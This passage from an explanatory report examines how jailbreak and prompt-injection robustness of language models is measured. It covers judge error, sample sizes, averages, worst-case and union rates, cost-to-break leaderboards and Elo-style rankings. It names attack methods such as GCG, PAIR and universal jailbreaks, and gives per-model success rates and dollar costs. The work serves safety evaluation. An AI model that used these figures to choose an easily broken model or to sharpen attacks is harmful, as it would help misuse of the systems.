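Gemini is the most vulnerable model according to the fixed rules, but Grok is the most vulnerable according to the model judge. Each figure comes from only thirty trials, and Gemini and Grok differ by a single trial under the fixed rules.

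The difference between the two averages comes entirely from one attack, in which a malicious tool has a name similar to a legitimate tool's. The fixed rule, which checked whether the model had called the look-alike, counted 60% of trials as successes for every model. The model judge also checked whether the model trusted or acted on the tool's output, and it counted 100%. On the other five attacks, both methods average exactly 80% because their disagreements cancel out. These results are therefore weak evidence that model judges are more lenient in general.

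Birhan and colleagues also had two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, judge 1,892 trials from their main benchmark. The judges agreed on 84.2% of them. Haiku judged that attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5 Mini than against GPT-4.1 (77.9% and 76.5%), but GPT-5.5 judged that they succeeded much less often (63.2% and 73.2%). Haiku also recorded lower success rates than GPT-5.5 did against the two Claude models, and higher rates against the other seven. That may be a bias towards related models, but nobody can tell which judge was wrong without human verdicts on the same trials.

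Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look safer. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, with one try per prompt, the average measured rate will be

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

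In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the expected attack success rate (ASR) is 46% for the first model if the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, and 60% for the second if those rates are 90% and 30%.

Judges disagree often enough to affect published rankings. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more resistant. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that the gap between the judges' verdicts varied greatly across attacks and models.

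Judging errors also accumulate with more tries. If a judge wrongly marks a share $\varepsilon$ of harmless replies as harmful, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed within $k$ tries with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. At an error rate of 1%, that probability is 63% after 100 tries. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the recorded successes by hand, especially for attacks that use many tries.

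### The prompts

If a supposedly forbidden request is in fact allowed, a model that answers it has done nothing wrong. Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which they said OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

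Kinds of harm are also hard to compare because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. A model may do worse on hate speech than on adult content simply because the hate-speech requests in the test are harder to recognise. An attack will also usually do better if it has been tuned on the same prompts that testers use to score it.

Even researchers who use the same public dataset often test on different parts of it. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, many without properly explaining the selection.

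### Confidence intervals

An ASR from a limited number of prompts is uncertain even if the testers have settled everything else. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ prompts, the interval is roughly

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

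If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for its success rate. The approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For an attack that never succeeds in 100 prompts, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas an exact calculation gives 0% to 3.6%.

To compare two defences, testers need an interval for the difference between their rates:

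$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Beyer and colleagues examined a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 313 harmful prompts of a public dataset called StrongREJECT. Reading the numbers off a chart, they estimated that o1 had failed to refuse properly on 39 prompts (12.5%) and Claude on 66 (21.1%). The difference is 8.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.97 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 14.4 points. Because the interval excludes zero, chance in the selection of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

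But those verdicts came from an automated judge, and the confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. Human verdicts in the same paper put the failure rates at 8% and 10%. With those rates, the interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the test no longer shows which model is safer.

Repeating tries on the same prompts doesn't make up for having few prompts. If testers try model Y 100 times on each of 100 prompts, they get 10,000 results, but every try on a given prompt comes out the same. Treating the results as independent would give a margin of about half a percentage point either side of 8%, but the correct margin, based on 100 prompts, is about 5 points.

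Many safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If two models have success rates near 50% and each faces its own random sample, testers need about 770 prompts per model to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5 percentage points. Testers can usually use fewer if both models face the same prompts, because they can compare the results prompt by prompt.

Small datasets are enough to detect large effects. Beyer and colleagues concede this and note that running strong attacks on thousands of prompts is expensive. Fifty prompts would easily show that an adaptive attack had raised a success rate from near zero to above 90%, as happened with several of the defences described earlier.

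### Guidelines and shared software

Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, several judges, full documentation of software settings, and comparing attacks at either equal effort or equal success rates. Anyone who introduces a new attack or defence should check the judge's verdicts by hand on a sample of perhaps 100 replies, since the new method may produce replies unlike any the judge has seen. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers publish the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, and correct the attack success rates statistically where those error rates differ.

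*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a software toolbox that puts much of this advice into practice. It includes twelve attacks and a companion package of thirteen judges, which warns users if their settings differ from those in the original papers. For every run, the toolbox records the number of queries, the time and the computation used. It counts the effort of finding an attack prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies to it, so a reader could see that Generation Exploitation and GCG had used their budgets differently. It can also sample many replies to each prompt. It stores the exact text that the model received, which is useful because some templates insert the current date, so the same test run a month later would use a slightly different prompt.

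Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but it can't ensure that the judge is equally accurate on every model. The toolbox also works mainly with models that users can download, and it assumes that any defence is part of the model. It therefore can't yet test many of the systems that companies buy, which combine a hosted model with separate filters.

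## Averages, worst cases and costs as single scores

Once the cells of an attack–defence table are comparable, testers can reduce each defence's column to one number. They usually choose the average success rate, the worst-case score, the union rate or the cost to break the defence. These scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, because each suits a different kind of attacker.

### Four scores and the attackers behind them

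Suppose testers run three attacks on the same ten forbidden requests. A role-play attack succeeds on requests 1 to 4, an encoding attack on requests 3 to 5, and a long conversation on requests 9 and 10. The success rates are 40%, 30% and 20%.

The average is 30%. For a set $A$ of attacks and a defence $d$, it is

$$\text{average}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a,d)$$

The average success rate across a set of attacks is the chance of success for an attacker who picks one at random, without knowing which works best against the defence. It is also the overall success rate for a group of attackers who each know one technique, as long as the techniques are equally common. If they aren't, testers should give the common ones more weight.

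The worst-case score is 40%, the highest of the three rates:

$$\text{worst case}(d)=\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a,d)$$

A worst-case score is appropriate when the attacker chooses an attack after the developer has settled on a defence, knows which single attack works best against that defence, and uses it for every request.

The union rate is 70%, because at least one attack succeeds on seven of the ten requests. With $J_{a,i}$ equal to 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if not,

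$$\text{union}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}J_{a,i}$$

In the worst case, the attacker tries every attack on every request and needs only one to work. If each attack uses ten queries, trying three can take up to thirty, so it would be unfair to compare their combined success rate with another attack's rate at ten. The attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone who hijacks an e-mail assistant can see whether the stolen file arrives, but a novice who asks for a chemical recipe may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

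For any defence, the average is never higher than the worst-case score, which is never higher than the union rate. The union rate can't exceed the sum of the separate success rates. Where it falls between the worst-case score and that sum depends on how much the attacks overlap. If the encoding attack and the conversation had succeeded only on requests where role-play also succeeded, the union rate would have been 40%. An attack–defence table doesn't show the overlap, so testers who want a union rate have to keep the result for each request.

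The cost to break a defence, meaning the price of reaching a chosen level of success, is a suitable score when attackers compare it with what that success is worth and give up or choose another target if it is too high.

Adding a weak attack to the list can lower the average but not the worst-case score or the union rate, which is a good reason to prefer those two when a developer chooses its own tests. But the worst-case score tends to be too high when testers measure many attacks on few prompts, because the top result is often high partly by chance. Suppose ten attacks each truly succeed half the time, and testers measure each on a separate sample of 100 prompts. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 58% on average. Testers can correct for this by picking the strongest attack on one set of prompts and measuring it again on another.

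At least one current tracker publishes what amounts to a union rate. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. Its 17 benchmarks include tests with hidden instructions in material an AI system reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the 15 attacks differed from one another.

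Nemotron's 94.3% would probably be lower as an average across the 15 attacks, but the headline figure doesn't show by how much. The average could be anywhere from about 6.3% (94.3% divided by 15), if the attacks hardly overlapped, to 94.3%, if they all succeeded in the same cases.

### Worst-case scores for image classifiers

Scoring a defence by its worst case comes from research on image classifiers. The 2017 competition described earlier ranked defences by their average, which hid how badly the winner did against the most effective attack against it. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank classifiers.

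An image counts as safe in AutoAttack only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Image researchers call the share of safe images worst-case or robust accuracy. It equals one minus the union rate, which is the share of images misclassified under at least one attack, so the worst attack is chosen separately for each image.

The number has a clear meaning because the attacker may make only small changes. In a common setting on RobustBench, each colour value of each pixel may move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The share of images on which some permitted change causes an error is

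$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left[f(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its true label, $\delta$ is the change, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any colour value may move. AutoAttack can miss a harmful change, so it may underestimate this share. But everyone who uses it is trying to estimate the same quantity, and a stronger set of attacks brings the estimate closer.

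Nobody has found an equivalent limit for text. A tiny change to a photograph leaves its subject the same, but one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attacker can completely rewrite a request and still ask for the same thing. The attacker also doesn't need to keep the input close to an innocent original. Testers could restrict attacks to a suffix of twenty tokens, but real attackers would have no reason to stay within that limit.

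Success is also harder to define for open-ended answers, which can be partly harmful, or harmful but wrong. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024)used classification tasks because they have a clear notion of correct behaviour.

The number of possible attacks is enormous even when testers use only known tricks. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid combinations of the 67 building blocks behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, even with at most one encoding or similar transformation in each. A language model's worst-case score is therefore only the worst result among the attacks that testers tried.

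### Two models in opposite orders

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models that anyone can download. It used 200 forbidden requests from HarmBench, allowed ten queries per request, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. A language model judged every reply.

They used three attacks. GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier, tunes a suffix. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. JailBroken picks at random from a set of stock disguises. Nine of the models faced all three, and these are the results for three of those nine:

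| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Tulu3-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | 31% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 42% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Average | 73.3% | 75.0% | 41.0% |
| Worst-case score | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Possible union rate | 98–100% | 83–100% | 50–100% |

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The average score favours the original by 1.7 percentage points, while the worst-case score favours SafeRL by 15. The 1.7-point gap is no bigger than the paper's margin of error for some single cells, so it doesn't show that the original is safer. On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, the average favours the original by 4.7 points (69.0% for the original against 73.7% for SafeRL), and the worst-case score still favours SafeRL (96% for the original against 84% for SafeRL). Some requests appear in both sets, so the second result isn't fully independent.

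SafeRL is much better against PAIR and much worse against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because its developers trained it on attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that training.

Either model can have the lower average, depending on how common each attack is. If PAIR and JailBroken are equally common, SafeRL has the lower average whenever GCG makes up less than about 30% of attacks. GCG needs access to the model's parameters, so a company that offers the model only as an online service might leave it out. The averages would then be 92% for the original and 79% for SafeRL. Leaving GCG out entirely understates the risk a little, because attackers can tune a suffix on one model and use it on another. When the researchers tried this, suffixes from a small Qwen2.5 model succeeded 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B.

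The GCG results also come from a weak version of the attack, which ran for ten steps with 128 candidates each. That is 1,280 candidates in total, about half a percent of the 256,000 in a standard run. The original model's main advantage might shrink or vanish under a longer attack.

The paper doesn't publish results for each request, so readers can only put limits on how often at least one of the three attacks succeeds. If the attacks succeeded independently, that rate would be about 99.8% for the original model and 98.6% for SafeRL. When one attack fails on a request, the others are probably more likely to fail too, which would make the true rates lower. Even so, an attacker willing to try all three might see little difference between two models whose worst-case scores are 15 points apart.

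The choice of score looks much less important for Tulu3-SFT, which has the lowest success rate of the nine models under every attack. It therefore has the best average, however the attacks are weighted, and the best worst-case score. Its union rate is probably the lowest too, at about 80% if the attacks are independent, compared with at least 83% for SafeRL. But a model can have a lower success rate than another under every attack and still have a higher union rate, if the attacks on it succeed on different requests.

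Tulu3-SFT is an intermediate training stage, and developers usually release the final stage. The three attacks had success rates of 54%, 79% and 90% against the final-stage Tulu3, so it was more vulnerable to all of them than Tulu3-SFT.

### Risk–compute curves

The same ten-query limit lets GCG use more computation than JailBroken, because GCG runs the model on 128 candidates before each query. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. They estimate that a model with $N$ parameters uses about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, and they report totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

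For each query limit $\lambda$, they calculate the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average compute it has used per request:

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{attack succeeds on request }i\text{ within }\lambda\text{ queries}\right]$$

$$\bar C(\lambda)=\sum_{t=1}^{\lambda}c_t\left[1-\hat R(t-1)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the compute that query $t$ requires, and $\hat R(0)$ is 0. The attack stops on a request once it succeeds, so it needs query $t$ only for the requests that earlier queries didn't break. The term in brackets is the share of such requests. Plotting $\hat R$ against $\bar C$ as $\lambda$ increases gives a risk–compute curve, which rises steeply if the model takes little compute to break.

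The researchers draw two summary scores from each curve. The compute to reach a success rate $\tau$, which they set at 50%, is

$$C_{@\tau}=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\right\}$$

They define average efficiency as the area under the curve divided by the compute at the largest query limit:

$$\mathrm{AE}=\frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}}\int\hat R\,d\bar C$$

A robust model has a high $C_{@0.5}$ and a low AE. The $C_{@0.5}$ results for the same three models, in TFLOPs, were:

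| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Tulu3-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Never reached | 189.0 | Never reached |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 | Never reached |
| JailBroken | 21.2 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

JailBroken is the cheapest attack against all three models. With it, SafeRL costs about 16% more to break than the original, and Tulu3-SFT costs more than twice as much as either. Ranking the models by lowest cost therefore gives the same order as the worst-case score. Averaging the costs of the three attacks would favour the original over SafeRL, because one of the original's three costs is infinite.

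AE can separate results that $C_{@0.5}$ can't. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% against Tulu3-SFT, so $C_{@0.5}$ is infinite for both, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's.

The whole curve can show a change in ranking that both summaries hide. Under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B is more robust at small budgets, but SafeRL overtakes it as the attacker's budget grows. A buyer worried about casual misuse could therefore reasonably choose the original model, while one worried about determined criminals could choose SafeRL.

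These scores also average over kinds of harm. SafeRL's $C_{@0.5}$ under JailBroken was about five times higher for harassment than for cybercrime. Its average efficiency was better than the original model's overall, but worse for cybercrime and illegal activities. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI agents for prompt injection, suggests looking at results for individual tasks as well as the aggregate.

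Measuring attack effort in compute makes large models look safer, because each query to a large model takes more arithmetic. The GCG attack needed twenty times as much compute against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model is about fifteen times the size, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute in each step. For the JailBroken attack, compute rose only 2.8 times, and the success rate after ten queries fell slightly, from 99% to 94%.

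The published figures don't quite follow from the formulas. The formulas count the judge's compute as part of the attacker's total. The judge has eight billion parameters and reads around 2,000 tokens each time, which should take about 32 TFLOPs, more than the reported total for breaking Qwen3-4B with JailBroken. The formula for AE gives a number without units between 0 and 1, but the paper reports AE per TFLOP, which would require dividing by compute again. The comparisons between models of similar size are probably sound, but the absolute amounts are not reliable estimates of the compute an attacker needs.

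### Costs with no upper value

When every attack fails, the cost to break is unknown and may be infinite. The "never reached" entries above mean that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten queries, though some might have reached it with an eleventh. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They know only a minimum survival time for those patients, and two patients with the same minimum could go on to live for very different lengths of time.

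FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives attack costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only a lower bound of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore shows that the last two held up better than the others, but not which of them is more resistant.

Timm and colleagues got the $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, so they also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first. This attacker takes combinations of known tricks in random order and tries each on eight requests. Any combination that succeeds on at least half of them goes through to a full test of 103. Roughly,

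$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per combination}\times\text{combinations tried}\times\text{redundancy}$$

The redundancy factor is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, since ten versions of one trick expose only one weakness. The estimates by type of harm are:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
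|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini wherever both have a price. In biology, the test can't distinguish between any of the four models.

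The two ways of calculating cost give different weakest points for Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses simple division to get a price of $24 for cyber, the lowest in any domain. The more elaborate method gives $206, the highest of Grok's four known prices. This method discounts near-duplicates and jailbreaks that only just pass, which may explain the difference.

The headline comparison also mixes the two methods, using simple division for the models that broke and the elaborate method for those that resisted attack. The gap is large either way, but the $14,200 bound is about 245 times Grok's headline price and only about 70 to 140 times its price under the elaborate method.

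The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. If an attacker skips the quick test on eight requests, Gemini's median price across the five domains rises from $393 to about $3,300, and Grok's from $164 to $925. Under every setting the researchers tried, Grok was still the cheapest to break and the two unbroken models still ranked highest. F5's composite score measures robustness differently, but it also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August 2026 (F5, *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

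The $14,200 figure reflects the size of the test more than it reflects the models. It comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If an event has probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tries, the probability that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives $p\approx3/n$. So if none of 1,000 random combinations works, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 do, and that an attacker would need to try more than 330 on average to find one. A longer test with no successes would raise the dollar figure, even for the same model.

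Three in a thousand is also a large number of combinations when there are more than 100 million possible ones. Assuming the random sample was representative, a model could pass the test and still have hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks.

Mistakes by the automated judge could push some prices up. Checked against human verdicts, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% that counts as universal. The misses must be less evenly spread in practice, because an even spread would also nearly rule out universal jailbreaks for explosives, and the test found many. Still, the judge's mistakes may explain some of the blanks in biology.

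A more skilled attacker may pay far less than the bound suggests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. Six hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,200. FAR.AI's later test of the model found no such jailbreak. Both results may be right, because OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch, though the institute couldn't properly check the final version.

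The time experts need to break a model can separate models that have the same worst-case score. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried. Every system would therefore have failed a worst-case test based only on whether a universal jailbreak exists. But the time needed ranged from about 10 minutes to 7 hours, and some of that improvement came within six months.

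The dollar cost of breaking a model depends on what the provider charges per attempt, so a provider that doubled its prices would double that cost without making the model any safer. The figures also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's testing tools, as if the attacker got them for free.

It also matters whether an attacker can reuse an attack. The compute figures for Qwen3-4B are per request, so an attacker with a hundred requests needs a hundred times as much compute. A universal jailbreak is largely a one-time expense. Someone who has paid $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 can use it on most other requests in the same domain, or post it online for others to use, until the developer blocks it.

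Attackers can also switch models. A company choosing a model for its customers needs to know how much it costs to break that model, but a government worried about chemical weapons has to consider whichever capable model on the market is cheapest to break. In FAR.AI's results that was Grok 4.5, at $102, and an even higher cost for Claude Fable 5 wouldn't have changed that minimum.

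## How to test whether attacks and defences form one order

Averages, worst-case scores and costs will put any set of defences in order, even if the order changes from one attack to the next. To find out whether the table contains a real order, testers have to compare its cells. They can first check whether one strength value per attack and one per defence can reproduce every success rate.

### When one number each reproduces the table

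Success rates are awkward to add and subtract because they have to stay between 0% and 100%, so statisticians use odds instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of ¼. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, can be any number. One number per attack and one per defence reproduce the table exactly if, for every attack $a$ and defence $d$,

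$$\log\frac{p_{ad}}{1-p_{ad}}=s_a-r_d$$

where $p_{ad}$ is the success rate in the cell, $s_a$ is the attack's strength and $r_d$ is the defence's strength. This invented table meets the condition:

| | Defence P | Defence Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker attack | 20% | 50% |
| Stronger attack | 50% | 80% |

The strengths are 0 for the weaker attack, 1.39 for the stronger attack, 1.39 for P and 0 for Q. For example, the stronger attack against Q has log-odds of 1.39, which means odds of 4 and a success rate of 80%. Testers can check the condition without calculating strengths by seeing whether a change of defence multiplies every attack's odds of success by the same factor. Here, replacing P with Q multiplies both attacks' odds by four. In a larger table, this must be true for each change of defence.

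If the condition holds, testers can also fill in blank cells. If nobody had run the stronger attack against Q, Q's average would be 50%, from the weaker attack alone. Testers could infer from the other three cells that the missing rate is 80%.

The condition is the formula behind the Elo-type ratings described earlier, with an attack and a defence in place of two contestants. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo system is based on it. On the Elo scale, the gap of 1.39 becomes 241 points. Chess organisations update Elo ratings after each game, raising the winner's rating by more if the win was unexpected. According to *SciArena* (2025), the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games, so leaderboards for language models usually fit the Bradley–Terry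 model to all the results at once.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that the best-fitting Elo-type ratings always predict each player's total wins correctly. In a complete attack–defence table with equally many test cases in every cell, the fitted success rates therefore have the same row and column averages as the real ones, and the ratings rank the defences exactly as their average success rates do. Replacing averages with these ratings gives a developer predictions for each cell but does not change the ranking.

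In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a pattern fairly close to the condition. They had 22 language models attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the log-odds of success to the gap between the attacker's and the target's capability, measured by an exam-style benchmark. For most targets, attacks succeeded less often when the attacker was less capable than the target. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their capability would suggest, so capability can't be used to measure the strength of every defence.

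Panfilov and colleagues also gave each target its own line, but the condition requires every line to have the same slope. Two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, which would make one target safer against weak attackers and the other safer against strong ones. The researchers kept only the best of four attack methods for each pairing, so these results can't show whether the methods rank the targets differently.

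### Order without exact ratings

The condition can fail even if one defence is better against every attack. In an earlier example, two attacks succeeded 5% and 60% of the time against X, and 10% and 90% of the time against Y. X dominates Y, meaning that it does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. But moving from X to Y multiplies the odds of success by 2.1 for the first attack and by 6 for the second. Assuming the condition held, someone who knew the other three rates would predict that the second attack succeeds 76% of the time against Y, instead of 90%.

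Changing the attacker's budget can break the condition. Suppose every prompt in the table for P and Q is equally difficult, and the attacker gets two independent tries instead of one. The weaker and stronger attacks now succeed 36% and 75% of the time against P, and 75% and 96% of the time against Q. Replacing P with Q therefore multiplies the odds of success by 5.3 for the weaker attack and by 8 for the stronger one. P is still safer against both attacks, so the failure may reflect the choice of formula and budget more than any real difference in how the attacks rank the defences.

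Elo ratings can rank contestants incorrectly when they face each other directly. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a family of three-player games with this problem in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 usually beats both opponents but wins only 55% of games on average, while player 2 wins 70%. Elo therefore gives player 2 the higher rating and wrongly predicts that player 2 will usually beat player 1.

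A defence that does better than another against every attack also has the better average, provided the attack–defence table is complete and has equally many test cases per cell. It can still get the lower rating if testers turn the table into head-to-head contests, or ask a judge which of two replies is more harmful, and then calculate ratings from the wins.

### Reversals

In the first two-by-two table, moving from X to Y raises the odds of success sixfold for role-play and cuts them by more than half for encoding. This rank reversal means that neither defence dominates the other, but it isn't a cycle, because a cycle among defences needs at least three of them. Larger tables can contain many reversals without a cycle. In the results of Ehghaghi and colleagues, for instance, PAIR and JailBroken swap ranks between models, but both rank above GCG on all three models shown earlier.

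Reversals can still leave the attacker and the developer with no stable pair of choices. If the developer uses X, the attacker does best with encoding, which succeeds 50% of the time. The developer can reduce that to 30% by switching to Y. The attacker then switches to role-play, which succeeds 40% of the time against Y, so the developer returns to X, where role-play succeeds only 10% of the time. The attacker then goes back to encoding, and the sequence repeats.

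Not every reversal has this effect. If role-play succeeded only 20% of the time against Y, X would still be safer against role-play and Y would still be safer against encoding. But encoding would be the better attack against both defences. The attacker would always use it, so the developer would choose Y, and neither would gain by switching.

### Cycles

This invented table has three attacks and three defences:

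| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A2 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| A3 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A1 succeeds more often than A2 against D1 and D3, A2 succeeds more often than A3 against D1 and D2, and A3 succeeds more often than A1 against D2 and D3, so the attacks form a cycle. The defences also form a cycle, because D1 is safer than D2, D2 is safer than D3, and D3 is safer than D1, each against two of the three attacks.

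The usual scores don't show any of this, because every attack and every defence averages 50% and every defence has a worst-case score of 80%. The Elo-type ratings are all equal, so they predict 50% in every cell, which is right for three cells and wrong by 30 percentage points for the other six. Replacing D1 with D2 would cut A1's success rate from 80% to 20%, but a buyer who saw only these scores might conclude that the defences are interchangeable.

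No pair of choices is stable here either, because the attacker can always switch to an attack that succeeds 80% of the time against the current defence, and the developer can always respond with a defence that reduces this to 20%. Both sides choose at random in the table's only Nash equilibrium.

Whether a cycle exists depends on what it means for one attack to beat another. Here, one attack beats another if it has the higher success rate against most of the defences, by any margin. If attacks were compared by their average success rate instead, there could never be a cycle, because averages can always be ranked, possibly with ties. Testers should therefore choose the rule before they look for cycles, and publish it with the result.

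### Separating the transitive and cyclic parts

Results are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of head-to-head results into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and ratings can reproduce only the transitive part. They looked at three Go-playing programs that form a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups.

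The split takes four steps:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so this example uses 99% for the policy version's wins over Zen.
2. Average each program's log-odds against all three programs, counting 0 for itself. This gives ratings of 1.25 for the policy version, 0.15 for the value version and −1.40 for Zen.
3. Subtract one rating from the other for each pair, to get the transitive part.
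4. Subtract the transitive part from the actual log-odds. What remains is the cyclic part.

| Match-up | Actual log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Policy version against Zen | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| Zen against value version | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

The ratings predict the wrong winner in the two match-ups with negative numbers in the transitive column. The cyclic part is a third of the sum of the actual log-odds around the loop. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a head-to-head table exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every group of three. The size of the cyclic part depends on how testers treat perfect records. It would be 2.72 here if they counted a perfect record as 99.9% instead of 99%.

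A large cyclic part shows that ratings can't reproduce the win rates, but it doesn't prove that there is a cycle. In the example where player 1 beats both opponents 55% of the time, the cyclic part is 0.98, even though player 1 is ahead of player 2 and player 2 is ahead of player 3. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proposes using a neural network to split the results differently, so that the cyclic part is zero whenever the results are transitive.

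Other researchers improve the predictions by giving each player more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues add two numbers to the Elo rating, and their extended formula picks the likely winner in all three Go match-ups. Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and predict that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_iv_j-v_iu_j)}}$$

If $v$ is 1 for everyone, this reduces to the Elo formula. Bertrand and colleagues report that their method predicts real game data better than Elo does, but a developer who needs two numbers per defence no longer has a single score.

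An attack–defence table has no direct contests between attacks, so the calculation differs slightly. Balduzzi and colleagues treat each score as a contestant's skill minus a task's difficulty, and estimate both from row and column averages. In the cyclic table, the predicted rate is 50% everywhere, and each row has residuals (actual minus predicted rates) of 30, −30 and 0 percentage points.

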